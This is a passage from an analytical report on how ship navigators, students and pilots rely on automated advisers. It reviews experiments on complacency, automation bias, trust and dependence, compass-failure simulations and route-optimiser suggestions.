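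One officer cannot realistically build a record long enough to justify skipping the check. To be 95% confident that the aid errs less than once in 18,000 recommendations, the officer would need to verify about 54,000 in a row without finding an error, which would take more than seven years at 20 a day. A manufacturer or a large fleet could pool enough records, provided that someone determined afterwards whether each recommendation had been right.

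Under this standard, an officer who follows bad advice into an accident has not always over-relied on the adviser. If the adviser in the hypothetical case really is wrong only once in 100,000 recommendations, skipping the check is the better policy, even though an unlucky officer somewhere in a large fleet will still have an accident.

### Does complacency explain anything?

Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki, who study how people supervise machines, made a similar argument about monitoring. Someone who divides attention perfectly between several instruments will still be looking at the wrong one when some failures occur, so a missed failure does not prove complacency. To diagnose complacency, they argued, a researcher must work out how often an ideal observer would check and show that the person checked less often. The 1993 experiment with the four dials does not meet this test because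 it measured how many faults people detected, not how often they looked.

*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* describes an attempt to calculate the ideal way to divide attention in a flight simulation with several tasks, one of them automated. The researchers assigned a cost to each way of dividing attention and applied the model to data from an earlier experiment. People with steady, highly reliable automation monitored it in a more costly way, which looks like complacency. But their monitoring became more efficient over time, and growing complacency should have made it less efficient. In this model, the best pattern of looking was the same however reliable the automation was, whereas in the cost calculation above, a more reliable aid warrants fewer checks. The same behaviour can thus count as complacent under one standard and sensible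 under another, so a charge of complacency means little until the person making it states which costs they assumed.

Dekker and Hollnagel (2004), in *Human factors and folk models*, used complacency as their main example of a "folk model", an everyday notion that researchers treat as a scientific one. They argued that it replaces one label with another instead of breaking the problem into things that can be measured, that no observation could refute it, and that people apply it to situations it was never meant to cover. If an investigator writes that an officer missed a ship because of complacency, and the only evidence of complacency is the missed ship, the word restates the outcome without explaining it. Dekker and Hollnagel wanted researchers to focus more on how people perform and less on states of mind that they can only infer.

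In 2008, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens defended three concepts that had come under the same attack: trust in automation, mental workload, and situation awareness, which is a person's grasp of what is going on around them. They cited many experiments in which researchers had measured these concepts through behaviour, bodily signs and questionnaires, and had distinguished them from performance. They also rejected the charge that claims about the concepts were unfalsifiable. Complacency is not one of the three, however, so a successful defence of trust or workload does not necessarily answer the criticism of complacency.

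Experiments are a more direct answer to Dekker and Hollnagel's charge of circularity. In the 1993 study, the group with steady reliability could have caught failures just as well as the other group. In the life-support simulation, Manzey and colleagues used logs of which readings students opened to measure checking separately from the eventual mistake. The logs don't record whether a student took a reading in, but the measure isn't circular. The objection holds where the missed failure is the only evidence of complacency, as can easily happen after an accident if nothing recorded where the officer was looking.

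Hollnagel and Dekker (2024) argue in *The ironies of 'human factors'* that their field treats variation in how people work as a defect to remove, although systems function only because people adapt to what designers and writers of procedures failed to foresee. An officer who skips a prescribed comparison to watch an erratic fishing boat is departing from procedure but may well be right, because the comparison would take attention away from the boat. They also cite the British psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who pointed out in 1983 the irony that organisations install automation because it does a job better than the operator, then ask the operator to make sure it is doing the job well. Where the aid is better, an officer who checks its advice will catch few errors and reject a good deal of sound advice, unless the officer has information that the aid lacks, such as a view of the other ship's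 lights.

### Relying too little

People also reject advice they would do better to follow. Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025), in *Transparent systems, opaque results*, summarise research on diagnostic aids in which people depend more on an aid as it becomes more reliable, but by less than the improvement warrants, so people fall further short of the ideal as aids get better. The paper also describes an earlier ship simulation in which an adviser was right 87% of the time, but students followed it in only 71% of cases.

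It is tempting to think that people should follow an 80% reliable aid 80% of the time. Some do roughly that, a habit known as probability matching, which Patton (2023), in *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use*, describes. Suppose there are two possible answers and the user has no means of telling good advice from bad. Always following the aid gives the right answer 80% of the time. Following it in a random 80% of cases and choosing the opposite in the rest gives

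$$0.8 \times 0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.2 = 0.68,$$

or 68%. Rejecting advice helps only when the user has some evidence about the case at hand. An officer who is uneasy about an adviser should therefore check more of its recommendations, and not simply overrule a few of them.

*Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection* compares how well people performed with an aid to how well they could have performed. Participants judged whether a signal was present, and the aid gave its own answer and an estimate of its certainty. The aid would be right about 93% of the time if signals were present in half the cases and both kinds of error were equally common. The researchers calculated how well people would do under various ways of combining the aid's judgement with their own, from perfectly efficient to very inefficient. Actual performance came close to that of the least efficient method. Pairs of people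 working together combined their judgements much more efficiently.

This seems to contradict the experiments in which people followed a wrong diagnosis without noticing. The results probably differ because of how often the aids failed and how visible the failures were. The adviser in the ship simulation made frequent errors, while the diagnostic aid in the first life-support experiment made only one, at the end. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) suggests that people expect automation to be perfect and so give its visible errors too much weight. It cites an experiment by Barg-Walkow and Rogers in which three groups used an aid that was right 75% of the time. Those told to expect 60% or 75% underestimated it, while those told to expect 90% judged it more accurately. The same officer could therefore reject too much advice from a camera system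 that often raises false alarms and check too little of what a nearly faultless radar tracker displays.

### When an aid is worse than none

Some aids are too unreliable to be worth having, and a widely quoted estimate from Wickens and Dixon puts the limit at about 70–75% reliability. Wickens and Colcombe, in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display*, explain that below this level people may keep depending on an aid even though they would do better to ignore it. Wickens and Dixon compared such an aid to a concrete life preserver that a person in the water clings to as it sinks.

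Zhang, Zhou and their colleagues tested aids on either side of the limit. Students classified shapes as nearer to a circle or an ellipse, with an aid that was right 82% of the time, one that was right 50% of the time, or no aid. They answered more slowly with the 50% aid than with no aid, although its suggestions were no better than guessing between the two answers. The 82% aid made no significant difference to their speed. These results fit the estimate, but the limit could lie anywhere between 50% and 82%.

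There are good reasons not to apply the figure to a ship's bridge. An aid that is right 75% of the time may help a novice who would be right 60% of the time and hinder an expert who would be right 95% of the time. A single percentage also doesn't distinguish misses from false alarms. Wickens and Colcombe tested student pilots with two versions of a traffic alert that were both right in 60 of 80 cases (75%). One missed 10 conflicts and raised 10 false alarms, and the other missed 4 and raised 16. The pilots made more accurate decisions and did better on a simultaneous tracking task with the version that raised more false alarms.

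The figure also depends on how common danger is. In that experiment, more than half the aircraft were on conflicting paths. If one tracked ship in 200 comes dangerously close, an alarm that never sounds is right 99.5% of the time but useless. An adviser far above the limit can also still need constant checking. If 10% of its advice is wrong, a check in the hypothetical case saves an expected \$400,000.

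### Trust is a poor guide to behaviour

Much advice on over-reliance recommends "calibrating" people's trust to match an aid's reliability, on the assumption that their behaviour will follow. In *The relationship of trust and dependence*, Patton and Wickens (2024) reviewed studies that had measured both and found that people who trust automation more do not necessarily depend on it more. An earlier version of the review in Patton's dissertation gives an average correlation of 0.15, which would mean that differences in trust account for about 2% of the differences in dependence. The 25 correlations in that average ranged from −0.23 to 0.71, and the highest came from a group of six people.

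Low figures like these may partly reflect small samples and imprecise questionnaires, but the link may also really be weak. Patton cites early experiments in which people's use of automation depended on whether they trusted it more than they trusted themselves. A newly qualified officer may doubt an adviser but doubt their own judgement more, and so follow the adviser every time. A heavy workload can have the same effect by leaving no time to consider an alternative.

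Across experiments that varied an aid's reliability, Patton and Wickens found that more reliable aids increased both trust and dependence, but trust ratings rose twice as fast. Officers who are enthusiastic about a software upgrade may therefore have changed their behaviour less than their enthusiasm suggests.

Trust may be more closely related to monitoring. Patton reports an average correlation of −0.31 between trust and how much people looked at the automation, so those who trusted it more tended to look less. She suggests that gaze may be the best behavioural measure of trust. But the average comes from only three correlations in two studies, one with 35 participants and the other with 6. She also excluded a study that found the opposite relationship, because its participants had to request the extra information instead of glancing at it.

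The evidence closest to navigation agrees with the main result. Pharmer and colleagues ran two experiments in which people avoided collisions in a simplified ship simulation. Both found a fairly low correlation between how much participants said they trusted the adviser and how often they followed it.

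## How often do navigators follow wrong advice or miss a fault?

In the most relevant experiments, students in a simplified ship simulation followed wrong advice to turn about 50% to 85% of the time. In a bridge simulator, 7 of 14 qualified officers failed to notice that a drifting compass was making the autopilot turn the ship. Neither figure applies directly to working ships, because both depend on how the researchers made the equipment fail and what they counted as a mistake.

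### Half a minute to avoid a ship

Pharmer and colleagues used a simulation from a series of four experiments with an adviser called Caskade. Two were published in 2020, and the 2025 paper brings together the other two. In the 2025 version, a student sees two ships from above. After 16 seconds Caskade recommends turning left, turning right or staying on course. The student then has eight seconds to pause the scenario and choose a turn of 15° or 30° to either side. The student cannot change the ship's speed or make a second manoeuvre. Six seconds later the student gets a score that combines how far apart the ships pass, how closely the ship kept to its original course, and whether the turn followed the collision rules. The students did 40 scenarios online, on their own computers, in about 45 minutes.

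Caskade uses the same three criteria. It gives a left turn and a right turn a penalty between 0 and 1 on each criterion, adds the penalties with equal weight, and recommends the turn with the lower total. In the first of the two 2025 experiments, which had 72 participants, the researchers made it recommend the opposite turn in 4 of the 32 scenarios that needed a turn, so its turn advice was 87.5% reliable. In the other eight scenarios, it always correctly advised staying on course. The students knew that Caskade made mistakes but not how many.

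The students followed 72% of the correct turn advice and 68% of the wrong advice. The difference was not statistically significant, so there is little sign that they could tell correct advice from wrong. In the second experiment, with 56 students, Caskade was wrong in 8 of the 32 scenarios. The students followed 75% of its correct advice and about 57% of its wrong advice, a statistically significant difference. The paper also reports that they followed 46% of the wrong advice for left turns and 54% for right turns. Those two figures cannot average to 57%, so it is safer to say that they followed about half of the wrong advice.

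The highest figure comes from the first version of Caskade, which Wickens, Fitzgerald and colleagues (2020) described in *Decision Aiding for Nautical Collision Avoidance*. According to Pharmer and colleagues, students in that study followed 85% of the wrong advice but only 71% of Caskade's advice overall, so they were apparently more willing to follow its wrong advice than its good advice. Each session contained so few errors that a handful of scenarios can change such a figure considerably.

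Over-reliance was also less common than rejecting correct advice. Out of every 100 pieces of turn advice in the first 2025 experiment, between 12 and 13 were wrong, and the students followed 8 or 9 of those. They rejected 24 or 25 that were right. In the second experiment, where Caskade erred twice as often, they followed about 14 wrong pieces of advice per 100 and rejected about 19 right ones.

### The preference for turning right

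Before they started, the students had learned the rules that decide which ship gives way and that this ship should pass behind the other, which in most scenarios meant turning right. In the first 2025 experiment, they followed 82% of correct advice to turn right but only 61% of correct advice to turn left. In the second, they followed 82% of all advice to turn right and 70% of all advice to turn left.

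Pharmer and colleagues think this happens because people can see at once whether a turn obeys the rule, but have to estimate the passing distance from two moving symbols. In 2020, Wickens and colleagues found the same preference for turns that follow the rules, even when those turns left the ships closer together.

The preference was weaker in a later study, in which the researchers told students that Caskade had taken the rules into account. Compliance with correct advice to turn left was 61%, compared with 48% in the earlier study. The explanation may have helped, because a student who knows that the adviser has considered the rule can assume there is a reason for breaking it. But the comparison doesn't isolate its effect, because the researchers also changed the algorithm and recruited a separate group of students. Pharmer, Wickens and colleagues (2021), who first reported the later experiment,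 had also changed the incentives so that obeying the rules counted towards the score.

Officers who habitually prefer the standard turn to starboard have some protection against bad advice, because an unusual recommendation to turn to port makes them doubt the adviser. The habit doesn't help when the adviser wrongly recommends a turn to starboard, because that looks like good seamanship.

### Wrong by what standard?

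A "wrong" recommendation in these experiments was the turn with the worse combined score, which is not necessarily the more dangerous one. For example, a right turn might have penalties of 0.6 for passing distance, 0.3 for efficiency and 0 for the rules, a total of 0.9, while the left turn has penalties of 0.1, 0.3 and 1, a total of 1.4. If the researchers made Caskade recommend the left turn, the advice would count as wrong because of its higher total penalty, but a student who followed it would keep the ships farther apart.

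In the second 2025 experiment, when Caskade was wrong, students who followed its advice passed the other ship at an average distance of 56 to 58 pixels on the screen, while those who rejected it passed at 21. Taken at face value, the students who caught the error ended up in more danger than those who missed it.

The combined score can explain that only when the wrong advice was to turn left. When the advice was to turn right, the better turn was to the left. If a left turn was penalized the full point for breaking the rules, its total could be lower only if it kept the ships farther apart. Students who rejected the advice and turned left should therefore have passed farther from the other ship, but the paper reports a much smaller distance. They may have made smaller turns than the others, or the published figures may contain an error.

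Passing distance was also a poor measure of judgement when no turn was needed. In the first 2025 experiment, students ignored the advice to stay on course about a quarter of the time. They passed at 69 pixels when they ignored it and 33 when they followed it, but the extra distance came from an unnecessary turn. The Caskade series is therefore good evidence of how often students follow an adviser's recommendations, but weak evidence of how much harm the adviser's mistakes cause.

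### A confidence score that made no measurable difference

In the second 2025 experiment, half of the students also saw a confidence score for each of Caskade's recommendations. The researchers made the score fall as the scenarios became harder, and made Caskade err more often in the hard ones. A scenario was hard if the ships would pass very close without a manoeuvre, which makes it difficult to see which turn is better. *When Transparency Fails* (Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg, 2022) had already reported the result of this experiment, so the two papers describe a single test.

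| Scenarios | Confidence shown | Correct recommendations | Share of advice that students followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 75–80% | 9 of 9 | 81% |
| Moderate | 70–74% | 8 of 11 | 73% |
| Hard | 65–69% | 7 of 12 | 64% |

The last column combines the students who saw the score with those who didn't, because the score made no significant difference. Students who saw it followed 76% of the correct advice, and the others followed 75%. For the wrong advice, the figures were 61% and 51%. The score may have made students more likely to follow wrong advice, but with 56 students that gap could easily be due to chance. Passing distances and ratings of trust did not differ significantly either.

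The design of the score may partly explain this result. The displayed score fell by about ten percentage points between the easy and hard scenarios, while Caskade's reliability fell from 100% to 58%. A student who took a score of 67% literally would still have thought the advice was probably right, and so would have had little reason to overrule it. The experiment is better evidence against this score than against confidence scores in general.

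Students depended on Caskade less when a scenario was hard, although Pharmer and colleagues had expected the opposite. They followed even its correct advice less often in hard scenarios than in moderate ones. The researchers suggest that students learned from the feedback that Caskade was less reliable in hard scenarios and trusted it less, and that they may also have overestimated their own judgement. In all but the easy scenarios, students followed the advice about as often as it was right, which resembles probability matching.

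### Experienced navigators and other ships' routes

In *Are You Planning to Follow Your Route?*, Aylward, Weber and colleagues (2020) tested a route-exchange tool with professional navigators. Each ship broadcasts the next seven waypoints of its planned route, and other ships' electronic charts display them. The tool also predicts where two ships will meet if both follow their routes at their current speeds, but it does not advise officers what to do. The International Chamber of Shipping, which represents shipowners, worried that officers would start judging the risk of collision from these routes instead of from radar and by eye.

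The researchers put 24 experienced navigators in bridge simulators in Gothenburg and Southampton. Each of the six half-hour scenarios involved three ships, with one navigator on each. Twelve navigators sailed every scenario with the tool and twelve without it, for 72 individual runs in each condition. The navigators breached the COLREGs 11 times with the tool and twice without it. Eight of the 11 breaches came in the scenarios that mostly involved crossing ships, where the right action was fairly simple to work out from the rules alone.

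Such a breach could happen when an officer has to give way to a ship crossing from starboard, but the chart shows that the other ship's route bends away in two miles. The officer might keep going because the ships will pass clear if both follow their routes. But the COLREGs make no exception for an expected turn, and the other ship may turn late or not at all. The researchers designed a scenario in the Dover Strait around this temptation.

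The breaches did not make the simulated traffic visibly more dangerous. Navigators with the tool acted earlier, at an average distance of 4.1 nautical miles instead of 3.6, and their closest point of approach was slightly larger, at 1.1 miles instead of 0.9. No ships collided. Aylward and colleagues counted as a breach any action against the rules within 3.5 miles and 12 minutes of closest approach, even if the navigators had agreed on it by radio. They recorded the radio traffic but did not analyse it, so some of the 11 breaches may have been agreed manoeuvres.

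The researchers also had too little data for a statistical test. The 13 breaches weren't independent, because the same people sailed several scenarios and met each other in the same traffic. If they had been independent, a split at least as uneven as 11 to 2 would have come up by chance about 2% of the time. The difference is suggestive and large enough to justify a bigger trial.

The navigators used the tool every time it was available, although 14 of the 24 thought the risk of over-reliance was high or extremely high. Seventeen considered its information trustworthy most of the time or always. Seventeen also thought that navigators would probably shift towards the chart display, and away from radar and the view from the window, when judging the risk of collision.

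Students rejected good advice from Caskade because of the rules, while the route display seems to have led experienced navigators to mistakenly set the rules aside. One difference is that Caskade only recommended a turn, whereas the route display gave navigators a reason to think the usual manoeuvre was unnecessary. Experienced navigators may also feel freer to depart from a rule they have applied for years than students who learned it a few minutes earlier.

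### Advisers that were never wrong on purpose

The Gothenburg trials of Wärtsilä's adviser, AIM, came closer to testing how professionals respond to advice on manoeuvres. But the researchers planted no errors, so the trials measured how often the 19 navigators agreed with AIM, not how often they would have followed wrong advice. Seven of the 19 were in their final year of training. Fifteen said beforehand that they felt positive or very positive about decision support, so the group may have been more receptive than officers in general.

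Interviews after the trials suggest that AIM's first few recommendations affected how navigators treated its later ones. Navigators whose own plan differed from AIM's early in a scenario tended to dismiss the adviser, and some called it dangerous. Those who agreed with it early seemed more tolerant when it later recommended something they would not have done. Early agreement may therefore lead to automation bias. It is weak evidence that the adviser will be right later, when the traffic has changed, and in simple three-ship traffic the adviser and the navigator will usually agree at first.

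In *Digital Technologies Can Modify the Decision-Making Process on Ship Bridges*, Martelli, Longo and colleagues (2025) tested a system that monitors for collision risks, works out which rule applies and draws an avoiding route on the chart. Two experienced masters sailed a foggy coastal scenario without the system. Two people with no maritime background, who could not have judged its advice, sailed the same scenario with it. They had to keep half a mile from a bulk carrier on one side and a sailing boat under engine on the other, and then return to their track.

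One master made slight turns at constant speed and the other slowed down without turning. The novices copied the adviser's route as closely as they could, "unquestioningly" in the researchers' word, and their results were similar to the first master's on measures such as passing distance and extra distance sailed. Martelli and colleagues present this as evidence that the technology lets inexperienced people carry out a manoeuvre that normally takes years of training. It also shows that the novices could not have helped if the route had been wrong.

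The researchers treated both encounters as crossings under Rule 15, which applies only to ships in sight of one another. If the fog hid the ships, Rule 19 applied instead, and it gives neither ship the right to stand on. An experienced officer might have questioned the use of Rule 15, but a novice could not be expected to. The trial had only four participants, and none of them sailed both with and without the adviser, so it can't separate the effect of the adviser from the effect of experience.

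### A compass that drifted

Researchers at Newcastle University studied a different kind of failure, in which automated equipment goes wrong and gives no advice. In *Investigation on the impact of human-automation interaction in maritime operations* (2018), Pazouki, Forbes and colleagues tested whether trainee deck officers would recognise an emergency that developed after the autopilot failed. Chan, Pazouki and Norman followed this up in *An Analytical Assessment of the Situational Awareness of Seafarers* (2020) with 14 qualified officers and 36 cadets at various stages of training.

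Each participant kept watch alone on a simulated bulk carrier heading due north at 14 knots, while completing quizzes and forms similar to the paperwork officers do on a real watch. Nine minutes into one of the 20-minute exercises, the gyrocompass, which supplies the heading to the autopilot and the displays, began to drift by 3° a minute. The autopilot followed it, so the ship turned while the displays still showed a heading of 000°.

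Participants could still have found the fault. The magnetic compass clicked as the ship turned, the clouds moved across the window, and other ships were not where they should have been. A second gyrocompass also showed the true heading. After almost seven minutes, an alarm warned that the ship was 20° off course. By then it was about half a kilometre off its track.

Of the 50 participants, 8 reacted before the alarm, 7 reacted after it, and 35 did nothing in the remaining four minutes. Half of the qualified officers, 9 of the 14 cadets in the last phase of their training, and 8 of the 11 cadets in the first phase missed the fault altogether.

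In another exercise, the rudder moved 7.5° to starboard and stayed there. This time 26 of the 50 reacted before the same off-course alarm sounded, and all the qualified officers eventually noticed the fault. After the alarm, 19 of the 24 people who had not yet noticed the rudder fault reacted, compared with only 7 of the 42 who had not yet noticed the compass fault.

A likely reason is that the radar display confirmed the rudder alarm but contradicted the compass alarm. After the rudder alarm, anyone who looked at the display could see that the ship was turning. After the compass alarm, the display showed a heading of exactly 000°, so the alarm looked false. This is an inference, because the exercises also differed in other ways. For example, the rudder exercise took place at night, and the ship turned faster. But if it is right, many participants may have checked the compass alarm and still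 reached the wrong conclusion, because the instrument they used to check it had the same fault.

Chan and colleagues suggest automation complacency or automation bias as an explanation. The experiment cannot confirm this, because it had no hand-steering group for comparison and did not record where participants were looking. It therefore does not meet Moray and Inagaki's test for diagnosing complacency. The compass fault was also harder to detect than the rudder fault, whatever participants thought of the autopilot.

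In 2022 the Newcastle researchers published results for 28 participants, 14 officers and 14 final-phase cadets. Twelve caught the compass fault, the fastest in 213 seconds. Both numbers match the results for the same ranks in the earlier group of 50, so these are almost certainly the same people rather than an independent sample. The later analysis adds that, of the participants who completed more than half of their paperwork, all but one missed the fault, and the exception reacted only after the alarm. The paperwork may have distracted them, but participants who noticed the fault may also have completed less paperwork because they stopped to respond to it.

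Nine of the 12 who caught the fault had first done an exercise in which fire alarms went off every 90 seconds, which may have left them more alert. But Chan and colleagues let participants choose the order of the exercises, so those who started with the fire alarms may have differed in other ways. Chan's 2024 thesis, *Transition towards autonomous shipping*, includes a further simulator study with 60 participants, who also had difficulty recognising and diagnosing faults in automated equipment.

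### What people lose track of on autopilot

In *How Does Maritime Situation Awareness Depend on Navigation Automation and Mental Workload?* (2023), Müller-Plath, Lehleitner and colleagues looked for an earlier stage of the problem, before anyone misses a fault, by measuring what people knew about their situation while everything was working. Sixteen students with no boating licence navigated a simulated 75-metre cargo ship through a Danish fjord, on one route by hand and on another with an autopilot. Half of them had a few simple side tasks, and the other half had more and harder ones, such as remembering a four-digit number for a minute.

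The researchers froze the simulation three times on each route, hid the screen and asked six questions about the ship and its surroundings. Students scored lower with the autopilot than when steering by hand, and lower with more side tasks than with fewer. The two effects added up, so students using the autopilot with more side tasks scored lowest. The autopilot did not appear to offset the extra tasks by freeing attention, but groups of eight are too small to rule that out.

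The autopilot worsened the students' answers most when the questions were about what would happen next, namely how far it was to the next waypoint and how the ship would change course there. The students didn't need to know about the next turn while the autopilot was on, because it would make the turn for them. Losing track of the turn would matter if the autopilot failed just before it, or if the planned route was wrong.

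Students using autopilot were worse at saying how many vessels were within half a mile, although the display marked those vessels in bright red. The difference was statistically significant, but it would not remain so after correcting for the six questions the researchers tested separately. On a seventh question, about buildings on the shore, students did slightly better on autopilot. Their attention may have moved from the instruments to the view, which would be a different problem from a general loss of alertness and, in clear weather, partly a good thing.

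### Misses and false alarms

Whether people over-rely on an aid's warnings or on its silence depends on the errors they have seen it make. Jackson, Sato and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Automation error bias, trust, and dependence behaviors*, in which 68 participants monitored simulated drones with a collision-avoidance aid. One version of the aid tended to miss conflicts and the other tended to raise false alarms. Participants complied more with the first version's warnings and relied more on the second version's silence.

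Both reactions make sense given the errors each version made. False alarms are often more noticeable than misses, which could have explained similar patterns in earlier research. Jackson and colleagues therefore made the two kinds of error equally noticeable, and the pattern remained. Trust fell by a similar amount with both versions, so a questionnaire about trust would not have revealed that people relied on the two versions differently.

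A ship's officer partly controls which kind of error occurs by setting the CPA limit. A larger limit produces more warnings about ships that would have passed safely, while a smaller one produces fewer warnings but leaves less margin for bad data. If officers behave like the people in the drone study, those who set a large limit will start to ignore warnings, and those who set a small one will take each warning more seriously. This is only a prediction about ships, because the experiment used drones.

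### From short sessions to a working life at sea

The samples of professionals are too small to give a dependable rate. Seven of 14 officers missed a fault, so the true rate among similar officers could plausibly be anywhere from 23% to 77%. In the whole group of 50, 70% missed it, which gives a range of about 55% to 82%, but that group included cadets who had never been to sea. The Caskade experiments had larger samples, but the participants were psychology students who had just learned two rules. Officers know many more rules and have seen how other ships behave, which should help them recognise bad advice. They also have habits and workloads that the students did not.

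The short sessions could bias the results in either direction. Participants knew that researchers were testing them in a simulator and watching them on camera, so they probably expected something to go wrong. That would make them more vigilant than an officer in the fourth hour of an ordinary night watch. But 20 minutes is a short time to find a subtle fault on an unfamiliar bridge, and some participants who missed it might have found it later.

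The largest gap in the evidence concerns rare errors. Caskade's turn advice was wrong one time in eight or one time in four, and the students saw a score after every scenario, so they soon learned to expect mistakes. An officer whose adviser is wrong only once in 1,000 recommendations may never notice a mistake. The experiments on first failures suggest that such an officer would be more likely than the Caskade students to follow the next wrong recommendation, but none of the studies at sea or in ship simulators has measured this.

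It is feasible to measure how often officers follow dangerous advice. Each officer would use an automated adviser through a long run of good recommendations and then receive one that was clearly dangerous. A study of about 100 officers, roughly four times as many as took part in the route-exchange trial, would be enough to estimate, to within ten percentage points, the share who follow the dangerous recommendation.

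## Do people accept poor routes from a route optimiser?

Some people accept poor routes, especially if the software displays its route before they have studied the weather. In an experiment with 30 airline pilots, four of the ten who saw a computer's suggestion from the start accepted a poor route, compared with one of the ten who had to draw their own. Nobody appears to have run a comparable experiment with ships' masters. The evidence from shipping comes mainly from accidents, and it concerns old weather data and badly set route checks more than bad recommendations.

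### How an optimiser finds the cheapest route

A route optimiser covers the sea between two ports with a network of points and joins neighbouring points with possible legs. For each leg it needs a forecast of wind, waves and current for the hour the ship will arrive, and a model of the ship that converts those conditions into speed and fuel use. Constraints rule out some legs, such as those that cross shallow water or meet waves above a set height. A cost function combines all other considerations into a single number.

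Take a leg of length $d$ from point $i$ to point $j$. The ship makes a speed $v$ through the water, a current adds $u$, and the engine burns $f$ tonnes of fuel an hour. If fuel costs $p$ a tonne, the ship's time costs $h$ an hour, and $k$ is a penalty for risk, the cost of the leg is

$$c_{ij} = (pf + h)\,\frac{d}{v+u} + k.$$

The optimiser can find the cheapest route without trying every one, by starting at the destination and working backwards. If $C_i$ is the lowest cost of reaching the destination from point $i$, then

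$$C_i = \min_j\,(c_{ij} + C_j).$$

Because the weather changes during the voyage, the software needs a separate value of $C_i$ for each time at which the ship might reach the point.

In *An Empirical Evaluation of Graphical Interfaces to Support Flight Planning*, Smith, McCoy and colleagues describe rerouting aircraft as a similar search. They found the cost function harder to define than the constraints, because planners weigh safety against fuel, time and comfort, and it is unclear exactly how.

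Suppose a ship making 15 knots can take a direct route of 600 miles or a detour of 690 miles. Fuel and the ship's time together cost \$2,000 an hour. A storm is moving towards the direct route, but the optimiser is using a 12-hour-old forecast in which the storm stays well away.

| What the calculation includes | Direct route | Detour |
|---|---|---|
| The old forecast, with calm seas on both routes | \$80,000 | \$92,000 |
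| The latest forecast, with heavy seas that slow the ship to 10 knots for 200 miles of the direct route | \$93,300 | \$92,000 |
| The latest forecast and a 1% chance of \$5 million in storm damage on the direct route | \$143,300 | \$92,000 |

With the old forecast, the optimiser recommends the direct route and displays a saving of \$12,000. With the latest forecast but no penalty for damage, it rates the two routes almost equal. The detour is clearly better only when the calculation includes both the new forecast and the risk of damage.

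Errors like these are more common in the recommended route than in routes generally. An optimiser compares many routes and picks the cheapest, so it is more likely to pick a route whose cost it has underestimated. The cheapest route also tends to run close to the constraints, because going farther round a storm uses more fuel. A small error in the storm's position can therefore put the ship inside it.

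### Thirty pilots and four storms

Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994), in *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, tested how such suggestions affect pilots. The 30 participants came from eight major airlines and had flown an average of 9,300 hours as commercial pilots. Each had to decide how to respond to thunderstorms ahead of an aircraft in flight, using one of three versions of the same planning software.

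With the first version, pilots drew a route by clicking on navigation points, and the computer filled in altitudes, fuel and arrival times. With the second, they could also set limits on turbulence and rain and ask the computer for the shortest route within them. The third had the same tools, but as soon as a case appeared, it also displayed a route that avoided all forecast turbulence and rain. The researchers told the pilots in this group that they could accept the suggestion, keep the original route or develop their own. All the pilots worked through the same four cases in the same order and described their thinking aloud.

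In the first case, a line of storms blocked the way from Portland towards Chicago, and all 30 pilots went north of it. Nine of the ten pilots in each group with computer-generated routes took the computer's version, which passed fairly close to the storms. Only two of those who drew their own route chose that path, while six kept farther away. Drawing the route leg by leg led them to enlarge the map where they could turn south, which let them see how close the shorter route came to the storms. Some then asked what would happen if the weather moved farther north than forecast. Most of the other pilots looked at a finished line on a national map and concluded that it was clear. Both choices were reasonable, but only the pilots who drew their routes thought much about errors in the forecast.

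In the second case, the computer helped pilots choose a better route. Four of the ten pilots who drew their own route went south, into headwinds, which took about eight minutes longer and used about 3% more fuel. Three pilots in that group never looked at the wind map. All ten pilots who saw a suggestion at the outset went north, as did nine of the ten who could ask for one.

The researchers designed the third case to expose a weakness in the software, which did not allow for forecast errors. Storms were scattered between Cheyenne and San Antonio, and the computer's default route ran east of them, through a gap between two severe storms that could grow and merge. A western route was safer but included some turbulence, so the computer would find it only if the pilot relaxed the limits.

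| Third case, pilots out of ten | Drew their own route | Could ask for a route | Saw a route at the outset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the poor eastern route | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Worked out more than one kind of route in detail | 5 | 3 | 9 |
| Looked at the weather radar | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Looked at the fronts | 10 | 6 | 8 |
| Looked at the winds | 5 | 1 | 5 |

In their report of the same experiment, Smith and colleagues describe this result as one design causing "four times as many pilots" to accept a poor route, but the counts were four pilots and one. A gap at least that wide would occur about 30% of the time even if the design made no difference. The change in the pilots' reasoning, which also appeared in the first case, is stronger evidence.

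Nine of the ten pilots who saw the computer's suggestion at the outset worked out an alternative, significantly more than in the other groups. But several of them still treated the suggested eastern route as the default. They rejected the western route solely because of moderate turbulence on its last third, then went back to the eastern route without examining it as closely. One of them said afterwards that he would have preferred the western route.

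By the definitions used for the earlier experiments, this is automation bias rather than complacency, because the pilots did check. Layton and colleagues object to explaining it as over-reliance. They call such labels "rather shallow", a criticism similar to the one Dekker and Hollnagel later made of complacency, and prefer to trace which display a pilot was looking at when making each choice. By their account, the pilot who chose the eastern route without any suggestion did so because he picked one leg at a time, moving away from the nearest storm at each step, and never compared the two sides as a whole. Another pilot who drew his own route went all the way round the storms and used 24% more fuel than the western route required. Making people do the work themselves therefore reduced one kind of error but did not prevent others.

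In the fourth case, the shortest route passed north of an isolated storm that was drifting northeast. Seven of the ten pilots who saw this route at the outset went north, compared with five in each of the other groups, but the difference was not significant. Some of those who went south accepted about 2% more fuel for a wider margin. Layton and colleagues considered both choices defensible and recommended that software display the best route on each side of a storm, so that users have to compare them. They warned that people might still fixate on the displayed routes and miss a better one.

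### The same test with dispatchers

Layton, McCoy and colleagues (1993), in *Design of a cooperative problem-solving system for enroute flight planning*, repeated the experiment with 27 airline dispatchers, who plan routes for a living and so might be expected to judge a computer's suggestion better than pilots do. Smith, McCoy and Layton (1997), in *Brittleness in the design of cooperative problem-solving systems*, then analysed the dispatchers together with the original 30 pilots. A brittle system works well in the situations its designers foresaw and fails in others. The usual safeguard is to leave the final decision to a person, but the researchers found that an early suggestion can affect how that person assesses the situation, which makes the person a less independent check on the computer than the designers assumed. One possible remedy is to have the person form a plan before seeing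 the advice.

During a six-month trial at Alaska Airlines that began in mid-2020, dispatchers accepted 32% of the route improvements suggested by an AI planner called Flyways, according to the magazine Aerospace America. This figure does not show whether they chose the better routes, which would require working out how the rejected ones would have turned out.

### What *El Faro*'s captain could see

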